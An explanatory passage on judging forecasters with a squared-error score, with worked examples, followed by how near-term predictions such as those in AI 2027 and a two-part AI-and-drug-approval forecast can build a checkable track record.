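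A single miss doesn't show that a 60% forecast was wrong, but many forecasts together can show that a forecaster is poor. One common score squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 95% scores 0.0025 if it happens and about 0.90 if it doesn't. Always giving 50% scores 0.25, so forecasters who average worse than that over many questions would have done better to give 50% every time.

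Near-term predictions let forecasters build a track record long before the singularity is due. *AI 2027* predicts that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company will have revenue of $55 billion a year and AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast. Outsiders can check the revenue much more easily than the speed-up.

Someone who expects superhuman AI to bring other technologies could make a similar forecast in two parts. The first would name a test of AI research and the date by which AI must pass it. The second might give a 70% chance that, within ten years of that date, new drugs will go from first human trial to regulatory approval in half the time they took in 2026. If AI passed the test and approval times barely changed, that would count against the forecast, but if AI never passed, the second part would remain untested.
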